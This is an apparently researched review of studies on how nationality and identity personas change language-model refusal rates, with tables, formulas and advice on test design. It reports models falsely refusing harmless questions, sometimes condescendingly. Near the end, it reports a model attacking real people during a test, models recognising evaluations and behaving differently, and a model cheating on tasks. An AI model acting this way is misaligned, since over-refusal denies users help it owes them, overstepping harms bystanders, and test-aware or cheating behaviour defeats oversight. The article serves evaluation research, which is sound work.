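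|---|---|---|
| Moroccan | 9% | 5% |
| Finnish | 8% | 5% |
| Irrelevant fact, such as a house number | 7% | (no equivalent) |

Of the five-percentage-point rise for the Moroccan in the first figure, any personal statement accounts for three points and any nationality for one more. The remaining point, the difference between the Moroccan and the Finn, is five refusals in 500 questions, which chance could easily produce.

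With names as the cue, the results for the two groups don't differ. To interpret this, the tester could ask the model in separate conversations where it thinks each user comes from. If it usually recognises the Moroccan names, the result is some evidence that the model treats the two groups alike when nobody mentions nationality. If it mistakes most of the Moroccan users for Iranians, the result doesn't show whether it treats the groups alike, and the tester needs a better cue.

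Averaging the two columns would hide all this. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue separately, along with the range between them. Khan and colleagues want researchers to register their methods in advance, so that they can't try ten wordings and publish only the one with the largest effect. For a national label, the most convincing result would be a difference between two countries that stays in the same direction under several wordings and under at least one cue that real users provide.

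## How do refusals change under personas?

Personas raise the refusal rates of some models, but by how much depends more on the model and the task than on whose identity is in the prompt. Some models that refused very often in 2023 and 2024 have successors that hardly refuse. Most of the experiments used harmless tasks, such as quiz questions, so they measured false refusals, not protection against serious harm.

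### When the identity is the user's

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They counted a refusal whenever the model chose none of the options.

| User's biography | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
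|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61% | 0.19% | 1.95% |
| American, highly educated | 3.32% | 0.05% | 1.16% |
| American, less educated | 3.01% | 0.02% | 1.55% |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77% | 0.02% | 0.60% |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9% | 0.03% | 1.83% |

Foreign nationality or little education alone made almost no difference to how often Claude refused, but the two together tripled its refusal rate. Comparing only educated foreigners with educated Americans would have missed this effect, and testing only less-educated foreigners might have led a tester to attribute it to nationality. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less-educated foreign users no more often than users without a biography.

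One of the less-educated foreign personas was Alexei, who comes from a small Russian village, likes fishing and old cars, and writes in broken English. Claude declined to tell such users when ovulation occurs or which process powers a nuclear plant, though it answered the same questions for others. It also withheld answers about weapons, drugs, Judaism and the September 11 attacks. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of its refusals to less-educated users. They acknowledge that language models caricature the people they describe, and that their generated biographies "may exaggerate results". Few real villagers would introduce themselves the way Alexei does before asking a factual question.

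Some of Claude's replies suggest that a model can mistake the user's persona for its own. Asked about beating inflation, Claude answered, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters," although the villager was the user. *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models* (Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2024) measured this confusion by asking the model who it was and who the user was. When the system prompt said only "I am" followed by an identity, the model took the identity for its own in 76.9% of the checks. Putting "You are a helpful assistant" in front reduced this to zero, and the model still identified the user correctly 92.3% of the time. Without that sentence, a test meant to use a user persona may turn into role-play, and the model may refuse because it is playing a villager who doesn't know the answer.

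Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran a separate experiment on country of origin, using the biographies of real doctoral students with the names, universities and countries changed. The figures by country are for accuracy, not refusals. Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly without a biography, 92.9% for an Iranian man and 91.3% for an Iranian woman. Its accuracy for the American and Chinese students was between 95.0% and 95.7%. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between the countries.

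With less-educated users, Claude's accuracy on the science questions was about 92% for Americans, 84% for Chinese and 80% for Iranians. Refusals count as wrong answers here, so they probably explain part of these drops, but the published figures don't show how much.

### Ethnicity, politics and football

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) gave GPT-3.5 requests that a model might reasonably decline, either to argue for a political position or to provide information restricted by OpenAI's terms of service, such as how people cheat on tests. Before each request, a simulated user gave a short self-introduction that GPT-3.5 had written. Li and colleagues kept only requests that the model refused for some of 22 sample users and answered for others. This selection makes the test sensitive to small changes, but it also makes the refusal rates much higher than one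 would expect for ordinary requests.

Asian-American users received more refusals than black, white or Hispanic users on every type of request. Women received more than men when they asked for restricted information. The differences by political affiliation were far larger. GPT-3.5 refused requests for conservative arguments 44% of the time when the user was a declared conservative and 76% when the user was a liberal. It refused requests for liberal arguments 40% of the time when the user was a liberal and 68% when the user was a conservative.

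Li and colleagues also tested whether a second set of biographies for the same ethnic group would give the same result. The two sets gave similar results for political requests, but they differed significantly on restricted information for both black and white users. It is therefore hard to tell whether the ethnic differences on restricted information came from ethnicity or from other details in the biographies. For example, Asian-American and Hispanic characters always named the country their families came from, while black and white characters often didn't.

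Refusal rates can differ even between fans of two American football teams. Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers received 5 points more refusals than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles on requests for restricted information, 7 more on conservative requests and 10 more on liberal ones. A 5-point gap between two nationalities would be no larger than these.

Part of the explanation may be that the model guesses a user's politics. Li and colleagues compared each user's pattern of refusals with those of declared conservatives and liberals:

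conservatism(q) = corr(r_q, r_con) − corr(r_q, r_lib),

where r_q lists the refusal rates for user q on each request, and r_con and r_lib are the average lists for the two political groups. The one Cuban-American character scored −0.05, while the other four Hispanic characters scored between −0.21 and −0.28. A Vietnamese-American scored highest among the Asian-Americans. Both groups lean Republican in real polls, unlike most other Hispanic and Asian Americans. With one biography for each origin this is only a hint, but it suggests that a national label could change refusals through the opinions a model associates with it. The whole design assumes an American user.

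### User personas with newer models

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) followed up the work of Poole-Dayan and colleagues with two newer open models and one nationality. In its prompts, users said they were black, white or Singaporean men who worked as sales executives, and asked for help finishing a sentence taken from Wikipedia. Qwen 3 never refused. Compared with the white label, Gemma 3 was 1.8 percentage points less likely to refuse under the Singaporean label and 7.5 points more likely under the black label.

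Only 38 of the 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías flagged were refusals in the usual sense, which cited a rule or flatly declined, and 15 of those went to the white user. The others were evasions, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt". The paper's counts imply that Gemma evaded about 4% of prompts when the user gave no biography, 29% when he said he was black, and an average of 19% under the other two labels. Giving a biography therefore accounts for more of the rise than being black does, and being Singaporean adds nothing to it.

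Other recent studies have found few refusals to compare. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports none in 450 answers to mental-health questions, whether the user was straight, LGBTQIA+ or gave no identity. But with 150 answers per group, a true refusal rate of 2% could go unnoticed.

Refusal rates had more room to differ in *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), because it used 654 posts about suicidal thoughts and counted a reply as a refusal if it only referred the person elsewhere or didn't engage. As a placebo, it also included users who disclosed something irrelevant, such as being a student. One of its six models refused 15.9% of the posts with no disclosure and 17.7% of those from a student. Under the study's other set of instructions, the same model's rate fell from 7.8% with no disclosure to 4.4% for the student.

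### When the model plays the part

A model can refuse a role-play prompt because of the persona or because of the question. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, assigned seven models 162 personas, ranging from "gay person" to Fidel Castro, and had them answer knowledge questions, complete attitude questionnaires and rate tweets for offensiveness. For comparison, they used "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it.

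Small differences in a persona's wording had large effects on refusal rates. Averaged over the tasks, Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of the time as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". On the attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was five times as likely to refuse as a "black person" than as an "african-american person", and three times as likely as a "homosexual person" than as a "gay person". No plausible safety rule would separate these near-synonyms so sharply. GPT-4 also refused 22.82% of the questionnaire items as the socialist Rosa Luxemburg and 97.85% as the far-right politician Jörg Haider, although its stated reason, that it couldn't answer as a real person, applied equally to both.

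These results weaken the same study's comparisons between groups. Across the seven models, the average refusal rate was 9.02% for "black person" and 4.31% for "white person". If the study had used only "african-american person" as its label for black Americans, the gap might have been quite different. The same could be true of national labels.

Luz de Araujo and Roth called refusals disparate when they varied more among the personas in a category than among paraphrases of "helpful assistant". Refusals were disparate for political figures, ideologies and specific professions in all seven models. The category closest to nationality, which contained names such as "Fatima from Arabia", didn't show a disparity in every model. The threshold was low, since the paraphrases all describe the model's default role. Some disparities may be desirable, such as the higher refusal rates for Adolf Hitler and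 for a "person with fascism ideology".

*From Anger to Joy* tested nationality personas for 110 countries, using three ways of assigning the role and 7,665 descriptions of everyday events. For each event, the model only had to name the emotion it would feel. Llama 3.2 refused 5.98% of the time for countries in Asia-Pacific and between 3.34% and 3.82% of the time for the other four regions.

The regional gap comes almost entirely from four countries. *From Anger to Joy* reports that Llama 3.2 refused 27.1% of the prompts for North Korea, 14.8% for Saudi Arabia, and 9.4% each for Iraq and Afghanistan. The other 18 Asia-Pacific countries average about 3.9%, close to Europe's rate. A regional average would therefore overstate refusals for most of these countries and greatly understate them for North Korea. Switzerland and Germany are also among the ten most refused countries, at just over 5%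 each, so dictatorship and war alone don't explain the pattern.

When given a North Korean persona, one small model with three billion parameters even declined to name an emotion for getting into a crowded bus. The other three models tested rarely or never refused, so it would be wrong to claim that language models in general refuse North Korean personas. Mistral 7B's refusal rate never exceeded 0.02% in any region, Gemma 2 refused seven times in about 2.5 million prompts, and GPT-4o-mini never refused.

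*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in models made in China, refusal rates were higher for female personas than for male ones wherever the difference was significant. Refusals also became less common as the researchers repeated their prompts, in every model and with every wording, so the refusal rate a tester reports depends partly on how many times the tester runs the prompts.

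### Sixteen models and fifteen personas

In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of a model's refusal rate is due to the persona rather than other factors. They tested 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 15 personas based on gender, race, religion or disability, but not nationality. The prompts asked how a persona, such as "a Muslim person", would label a text, so the model was acting as a persona judge.

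The three tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness, and rating offensiveness. The researchers wrote nine versions of each question by combining three phrasings with three levels of strictness about the answer's format. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they paired each text with ten random combinations of persona and wording, which gave 127,010 prompts for each model. All the tasks were harmless, so every refusal was a false refusal.

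| Model | Inference | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 12.56% | 35.69% | 87.36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06% | 1.59% | 23.45% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0.10% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 0.15% | 11.86% | 17.27% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.08% | 0.03% | 0.19% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05% | 7.71% | 13.18% |
| Average of all 16 models | 1.37% | 5.64% | 14.68% |

Newer models do not always give fewer false refusals. Refusals nearly disappeared in later Llama and Qwen models but rose between the first and second generations of Gemma. Without the two Llama 2 models, the average refusal rate falls from 14.68% to about 5.1% for offensiveness and from 5.64% to about 1.7% for politeness.

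To rank the causes, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used a measure of how far the refusal rate moves when one learns a single fact about the prompt. In its simplest form, this is

importance(X) = average over x of |P(refusal | X = x) − P(refusal)|,

where X might be the task and x the rating of politeness. Applied to the full table of 16 models, the formula gives about 9 percentage points for the choice of model and 5 for the choice of task. In the researchers' own ranking the model came first, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. They conclude that earlier work overestimated the effect of personas.

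That conclusion holds for the pooled data but not for every model. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused about 75% of the prompts without a persona, and adding one raised the rate by only 12 points. Qwen 1.5 32B refused no prompts without a persona and 17.27% with one, while Gemma 2 9B went from 0.03% to 13.18%. Refusals by these two models depended on the persona, which a tester who read only the pooled ranking might wrongly decide to ignore.

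Refusal rates also varied with the persona's identity. Across all models and tasks, the rate was 14.67% for a black person, 12.34% for a white person and 8.33% for a Muslim, compared with 4.32% for a man and 4.24% for an able-bodied person. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues point to bias against vulnerable groups as an explanation, but the high rate for a white person doesn't fit that well. The models may have been reacting to any mention of black or white people next to an offensive text.

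The low rank of wording is misleading for a similar reason. When the prompt left the answer format open, Qwen 1.5 32B refused 51.98% of the offensiveness questions and Gemma 2 9B refused 39.65%. Open wordings made up a third of the prompts, so they alone would produce overall refusal rates of 17.3% and 13.2%. The rates in the table are almost exactly the same, so the two models almost never refused when told to reply with only a label.

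Some of these replies may not have been refusals. The automatic search counted any reply that began with "No," which is also a natural way to start answering whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive.

### When the nationality belongs to someone else

In the experiments so far, the right response was nearly always to answer. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, used requests that a model should always refuse. They wrote 800 templates asking for demeaning or hateful text about a group of people, and filled in each one with 41 groups in turn, including 21 nationalities. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, running Gemini with its adjustable safety filter both off and on.

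Americans, Canadians and the French consistently had some of the lowest refusal rates, while Mexicans had one of the three highest in every model. The other frequently refused nationalities varied by model: Chinese people and Iranians with GPT-4o, Ethiopians and Congolese people with Llama, and Ethiopians, Turks and Indians with Gemini. A low rate is the worse result here because it means that the model was more willing to insult the French than the Mexicans, whereas on a quiz it would have meant better service.

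Combining a frequently refused nationality or religion with "men" or "women" usually gave a refusal rate between the rates for the two groups separately, but Mexican women were an exception. Khorramrouz and Levy ran each prompt only once. They checked 500 classifications against human judgement and found that their method identified refusals well but often confused full compliance with compliance with a disclaimer. The refusal rates are therefore more reliable than the breakdown of the remaining replies.

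The prompts don't say who is asking, so none of this shows how the models treat Mexican users.

Refusals also depend on the type of content. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested refusals of politically sensitive material from different countries and found similar rates across countries. The rates differed between models. Llama 8B refused often whichever country the material concerned, and Mixtral rarely did. A model may protect Mexicans as a people without refusing material about Mexican politics especially often.

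Comparisons between groups can also mislead when the prompts differ in more than the group. If one nationality appeared mainly in hateful internet posts and another mainly in harmless ones, a model that refuses hate consistently would refuse prompts mentioning the first nationality more often. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) corrects for this, and the remaining gaps are at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 2.16 for Teuken. Khorramrouz and Levy avoided the problem by using the same templates for every group.

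### Harmful requests from identified users

Testing safety invariance requires harmful requests from users whose identity the model has been told. Vijjini and colleagues ran this test on several models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Their main set of 31 identities included religions, and racial groups such as "African" and "Asian", but no nationalities. The harmful requests came from two collections. Do-Not-Answer includes mild cases, such as a request for a dirty joke, and StrongReject has more dangerous ones, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. A model's safety score was the percentage of these requests that it didn't fulfil.

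Giving GPT-3.5 any identity made it refuse harmful requests more often than with none. The size of the increase varied clearly between identities on Do-Not-Answer, but much less on StrongReject. Vijjini and colleagues point out that developers train most models heavily to refuse the most dangerous requests, which leaves less room for identity to affect refusals.

Other models followed different patterns. Most identities slightly raised the safety score of Llama 2 70B, while gender identities lowered the scores of several models. It was fairly common for models to tend to refuse more when the user was a minor and less when the user was non-binary. Refusing minors more often is easy to defend, at least when the request is for dirty jokes.

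Vijjini and colleagues summarise the variation between identities as

PB = √(average over u of ‖f(u) − μ‖²),

where f(u) is a model's performance for user u, with safety and accuracy as its two coordinates, and μ is the average performance over all users. The open models scored between 1.63 and 4.76. A score of zero would mean that the model treated all the identities alike, but it could still treat them differently from a user who disclosed nothing. It could also treat everyone equally badly. And because the score combines safety with accuracy on school subjects, it can't show by itself that a model protects some users less than others.

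Telling Llama 3.1 8B that its safety and reasoning shouldn't depend on the user's identity roughly halved its score, from 3.53 to 1.84. But such instructions often made the models less accurate.

The same identities can also cause false refusals. In one example, a model told that its user was Muslim refused to calculate the profit from renovating and selling a house, saying that the question encouraged fraud. A model that starts refusing both bomb instructions and arithmetic has become more cautious without getting better at recognising danger. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that, across 13 models, changing the system prompt altered a model's overall tendency to refuse much more than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Those prompts told models, for instance, to favour answering or refusing, and did not give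 the user a culture, but the result is still a good reason to test the same persona, such as a Moroccan user, with both harmful and harmless requests.

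## What can a change in refusals show, and what can it hide?

A model may decline the same question for several reasons, and a refusal rate does not separate them. Suppose a tester tells a model to answer as a Moroccan and asks whether divorce can ever be justified. If the model declines, it may have classed the request as harmful, perhaps because it invites stereotypes of Moroccans. It may refuse to play a person of any nationality, or to discuss divorce with anyone. The prompt may also leave out something the model needs, such as the answer scale.

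### Telling the reasons apart

A model's explanation for refusing is a poor guide to why it refused. GPT-4 declined to play a far-right politician, saying it couldn't answer as a real person, but usually agreed to play Rosa Luxemburg, who was also a real person. It is more reliable to change one part of the prompt at a time and see whether the model then answers.

| Possible reason for the refusal | Changed prompt that should get an answer |
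|---|---|
| The model classed the request as harmful | Same subject, harmless request: "What share of Moroccans say divorce is justifiable?" |
| It won't adopt the persona | Same question without the role: "How would an average Moroccan answer?" |
| It avoids the subject | Same persona, bland question: "How important is family in your life?" |
| The prompt lacks context | Same question, with the answer scale and the purpose spelled out |

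One changed prompt is rarely enough to show why a model refused. A model that avoids the subject of divorce and a model that objected only to the original request would both answer the question about family. The request for survey figures separates them, because only the first model would decline it. Some refusals happen only when a prompt combines two elements, such as a Moroccan persona and a question about divorce, and changing either would remove them. To find these, the tester has to try the persona and the subject together, and each without the other.

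Some apparent refusals contain answers. In the survey experiment by Zahraei and colleagues, which covered 26 models and 16 countries, a small language model flagged responses as refusals. Three people then read 500 of the flagged responses and judged that 136 contained a real answer. A model might write that it had no access to survey data but would guess 3. Other models failed to play the persona and introduced themselves as AI assistants, but still answered the question with a number.

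### What to compare a persona with

In English, the 26 models refused 24.1% of the sensitive questions when prompted to imagine being from one of the 16 countries, and 21.8% of the same questions with no nationality in the prompt. The persona therefore added only 2.3 percentage points overall, and most of the refusals probably had to do with the questions themselves. A tester who ran only the persona prompts might blame the persona for those refusals.

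A role-play test also needs an irrelevant persona, for the same reason that a test of user cues needs an irrelevant fact. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much this control can matter, though it varied personality rather than nationality. Bose repeated several classic psychology experiments on language models, including one in which people divide points between two groups that differ only in something trivial, such as whether their members prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B refused to divide the points in 23.8% of runs when it had no persona and the prompt named the experiment. When a sentence described the model as warm and cooperative, the rate fell to 2.5%.

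Agreeableness can't explain the fall in refusals, because the rate was 1.9% even with a persona that was sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. Bose adds that seeing this effect with two opposite personas doesn't prove that any identity would produce it, because both describe a personality. Testing that would take a persona with no traits, such as a bare name.

Personas reduced refusals here but raised them for some of the models Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested. Testers therefore have to measure the persona effect with the same model and task, rather than subtract a standard value. The irrelevant persona should also describe the same party as the nationality, whether that is the model or the user. "You are a keen gardener" is a control for "You are Moroccan", but a test of how the model treats Moroccan users needs "The user is a keen gardener".

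### Does a refusal mean that the model has no answer?

Zahraei and colleagues classed 29 of their 864 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality and domestic violence, and 47 as benign. Models fully trained to follow instructions refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. The 11.5-point difference fits the explanation that models avoid certain subjects. That explanation doesn't fit the refusals of benign questions, which include how important family is. Some of those refusals may come from the persona, missing context or counting errors.

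The models varied widely. ALLaM, a model specialised in Arabic, refused sensitive questions 37.6 points more often than benign ones, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference. Larger models weren't reliably better or worse.

The researchers also wanted to know whether a model that refuses has an answer it isn't giving. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. At the point where a refusal began, they looked only at the probabilities of the permitted answers, for example the numbers 1 to 4, rescaled them to add up to 1 and took the average. They scored this average against the survey with

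accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (length of the scale).

If the survey average is 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model's answer is 2, the accuracy is 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6. On the sensitive questions, the unspoken answers behind refusals averaged 0.718, and freely given answers averaged 0.690. The unspoken answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models with some instruction training. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that training often suppresses cultural knowledge without erasing it.

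On a four-point scale, the two scores correspond to typical errors of about 0.85 and 0.93 points, so the unspoken answers were only slightly better. There are also reasons to doubt that the difference reflects hidden knowledge:

- The models didn't refuse and answer the same questions, and the refused ones may simply have been easier to get right.
- The comparison appears to set an average of probabilities against a single chosen number. If the survey average is 2.5 and a model is evenly torn between 1 and 4, its average is exactly right, but either number it could write would be 1.5 points off. If models are more torn about questions they refuse, the refused questions will score better for this reason alone.
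- In most models, the unspoken answers favoured the majority opinion of the country in the prompt only slightly over the majority opinions of other countries, or not at all. Whatever a model was withholding under a Moroccan persona, little of it was specific to Morocco.

Other evidence supports suppression more directly. When Zahraei and colleagues left out replies that probably weren't true refusals, the gap between refused and answered questions grew slightly, to 0.030. They could also make refusals appear or disappear by changing the models' internal activity during a reply. When they removed a refusal, the model gave the answer that its probabilities had indicated. This shows that some refusals suppress an answer, but not that the answer accurately describes Moroccan opinion.

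One of the models, OLMo 32B, has published versions from several stages of training. It refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after the first stage of instruction training and 35.7% after the last, while the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 0.599 to 0.667. This increase in refusals also looks like reluctance to answer rather than a loss of knowledge. But the version from before instruction training failed to answer 20.5% of the sensitive questions, probably because it hadn't yet learned to answer questions reliably. An automatic count records these failures as refusals too.

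The study's main weakness is that it has only 29 sensitive questions, which its authors chose themselves. They collected a great many replies by varying the model, country and prompt, but more replies to the same questions can't show what would happen with other questions. When they used three language models to pick a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, including the original 29, the difference in average accuracy disappeared. The unspoken answers still matched the spread of human opinion better in most of the instruction-trained models. Zahraei and colleagues think that suppression affects only the few subjects that safety training targets. They may be right, but the difference could also have disappeared because the original 29 questions were unusual in some other way.

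### "Imagine you are" and "how would an average person respond"

Each question came in several versions, and comparing them shows how much the refusal rate depends on the role. These are the rates for the sensitive questions, averaged over all 26 models.

| Prompt | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| English, no nationality | 21.8% |
| English, "imagine you are" | 24.1% |
| English, "how would an average person respond" | 17.6% |
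| Native language, "imagine you are" | 16.2% |
| Native language, "how would an average person respond" | 16.4% |

In English, refusals fell by 6.5 points, about a quarter of the in-role refusals, when the models were asked the same question about an average person from the country instead of being asked to answer as one. The models were apparently more likely to refuse to voice an opinion as a Moroccan than to report one. Answers about an average person were also more accurate on the sensitive questions, but they varied less and so matched the full range of human answers slightly less well. A tester who rewords a prompt to avoid refusals may therefore get simulated people who are even more alike.

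Prompts in Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered refusals too, mostly when they included a role. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that models misjudge risk in other languages because developers do safety training mainly in English. They also write that native-language prompts raised refusals when the question was about an average person, but in their figures for the sensitive questions, refusals fell slightly, from 17.6% to 16.4%.

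Nearly every model, including those specialised in Arabic, was less accurate in the countries' own languages, so the lower refusal rates don't mean that the models understood the countries better. The answers for the 14 Arabic-speaking countries were identical on 66.5% of the questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English. A tester who looked only at refusals would have seen an improvement and missed that the models were telling the countries apart less often.

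### What happens when testers delete refusals

Zahraei and colleagues scored the models' answers as most accurate for Palestine, which also had the highest refusal rate of the 16 countries, at 35.2%. If they had ignored the refusals, Palestine would have looked like the best-served country.

Researchers who study bias often discard refusals, because there is little for a prejudice-detection tool to analyse in "I can't assist with that request". Kashif and colleagues examined what this removes. Of their prompts about people with a mental illness, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 when the person was North Korean and 20 of 60 when the person was American, while Gemma 3 and Mistral refused none. Discarding the refusals left 17 of Llama's replies about North Koreans and 40 about Americans, and the text of those replies did not show the difference in refusals.

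Keeping the refusals in the count doesn't solve the problem if the scoring tool treats them as harmless. Suppose the tool flags 8 of the 17 remaining replies about North Koreans as biased and 8 of the 40 about Americans, or 47% against 20%. If the refusals are counted and the tool flags none of them, the rate is 8 in 60, or 13%, for both groups, and the model seems to treat them equally because it refused more of the prompts about North Koreans.

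Kashif and colleagues tested seven real tools, including word lists and language models acting as judges, and saw milder versions of this. When Llama 3.1 was the judge, it flagged replies about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as replies about Americans, but the ratio fell to 2.03 when refusals were included. One word list did react to the refusals, but only because its software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and the list of hurtful words happened to contain "can".

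A better judge wouldn't help much, because it evaluates one reply at a time and can't detect when a model refuses one group but answers another. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting both the refusal rate for each group and the amount of bias in the replies that aren't refusals.

### Which conclusions the North Korean counts support

The same counts can seem to support several claims, but most of them need evidence that the experiment didn't collect.

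| Claim | Do the counts support it? |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 refused these prompts more often when they named a North Korean | Yes |
| Language models in general do this | No, since the other two models refused nothing |
| Prejudice against North Koreans caused the refusals | Not yet, since there are other possible causes |
| North Korean users get more refusals | No, since the prompts don't identify the user |
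| Llama 3.1 treats North Koreans worse | Only if an answer would have served them better |

The first claim is well supported. Kashif and colleagues ran 30 scenarios twice for each nationality, so the 60 replies aren't 60 independent observations. The researchers allowed for this and estimated that the refusal rate for North Koreans was between 1.52 and 3.31 times the rate for Americans. They also wrote a second set of prompts, which asked what someone should do in areas such as housing and caregiving. Llama refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The result comes from a compressed version of one small model, so it is weak evidence about the largest current models.

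The cause is harder to establish. Kashif and colleagues point out that North Korea is under sanctions, and the model may have learned to be careful with any request that could involve them. Comparing the scenarios could help to test this. Renting a room to someone might conceivably raise a question about sanctions, but marrying into their family hardly would. If refusals were as common in the marriage scenario, sanctions would be a less likely explanation. The experiment also needs a version with no nationality to show whether "North Korean" raised the refusal rate or "American" lowered it.

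As for worse treatment, half of the second set of prompts concerned helping the person and half concerned declining to help. Refusing to discuss helping a North Korean with housing could deprive him of something, while refusing to discuss turning him away might protect him. Llama refused 58 of the 60 prompts, and therefore at least 28 of the 30 in each half, so it wasn't choosing the reply that was better for the North Korean.

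### Failing a test and passing it

Safety invariance is a claim about every user. For any seriously harmful request x and any two users u and v, it requires that

P(refusal | x, u) = P(refusal | x, v).

One clear exception is enough to disprove a claim of this kind. If a model refuses a request for bomb-making instructions 99% of the time for a Finnish user and 90% of the time for a Moroccan user, and the difference persists when the tester repeats the experiment, the model isn't invariant for that prompt. The tester doesn't need to know how common the prompt is or why the difference arises. The Llama counts disprove a similar claim, that the model is equally willing to discuss people of any nationality, but they don't concern protection from serious harm.

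If the tester finds no difference, the conclusion is much weaker, even for the prompts in the test. A model that refuses none of n independent prompts could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 3/n, which is 5% for 60 prompts. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%, a tester would need about 6,700 independent prompts for each group.

A refusal rate can also be too low or too high to show a difference between personas. Gemma 3 and Mistral refused no one, so they would have passed this test whatever they associated with North Korea. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test also passes. That result is reassuring about those requests, but it can't show whether the user's nationality would matter for a request that is harder to classify.

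Opposite effects may also cancel out. In an unusually exact case from Bose's point-sharing experiment, telling the model which experiment it was in raised refusals from 14.4% to 23.8% for the groups named after Klee and Kandinsky, but lowered them from 19.4% to 10.0% for invented groups assigned by a coin toss. The average over both kinds of group stayed at 16.9%, so a tester who reported only the average would have found no effect. A persona's nationality could similarly raise refusals about medicines and lower them about chemistry.

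Real users give cues that the test didn't include and ask about subjects that the tester never thought of. A pass shows only that the tester found no difference with the requests and cue used in the test.

### When the cue is unrealistic

Critics can object that a failure may be as uninformative as a pass if the persona is as artificial as the Russian villager used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues. If a model refuses only when given such a caricature, real users may never see those refusals.

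Some evidence from outside persona research supports the objection. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. A failure in an artificial setting can therefore exaggerate how badly a model behaves in use.

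By contrast, in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with its task. This happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

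That advice doesn't apply to every persona test, because it matters whether refusals fall or rise. Suppose that calling the user Moroccan makes a model more willing to explain how to make a poison. This is a real weakness even if Moroccans don't introduce themselves that way, because anyone who wants the poison can type the sentence. If the same sentence makes the model refuse harmless questions about medicines, the people it would harm are Moroccans who give a cue with a similar effect. In that case the objection that the cue is unrealistic matters, and the tester needs to repeat the result with a cue that users really provide.

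The failure has some value even in the second case. If the model refuses more often for a Moroccan than for a Finn or a keen gardener, the nationality can affect its decision to refuse. That is a good reason to look for the same effect in ordinary conversations, though we can't use the result to estimate how often the effect occurs there.

### Does the model recognise the test?

An audit for bias stops working if the model sees through it, and a stray remark about nationality may give the purpose away.

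Recent models do consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor advanced models are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That model is a successor of the one in the July incident, but the test didn't concern cultural personas. A model that considers the question in nearly every run may be reacting to tests in general, in which case leaving the nationality out of the prompt wouldn't make it less suspicious.

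*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that noticing a test is also different from changing behaviour because of it. Anthropic's audit found that in 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice it made. By cheema's account, Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether the model's behaviour got better or worse as a result, or by how much.

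Telling a model about the test has had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative, and cheating on a task is a different behaviour from refusing a question.

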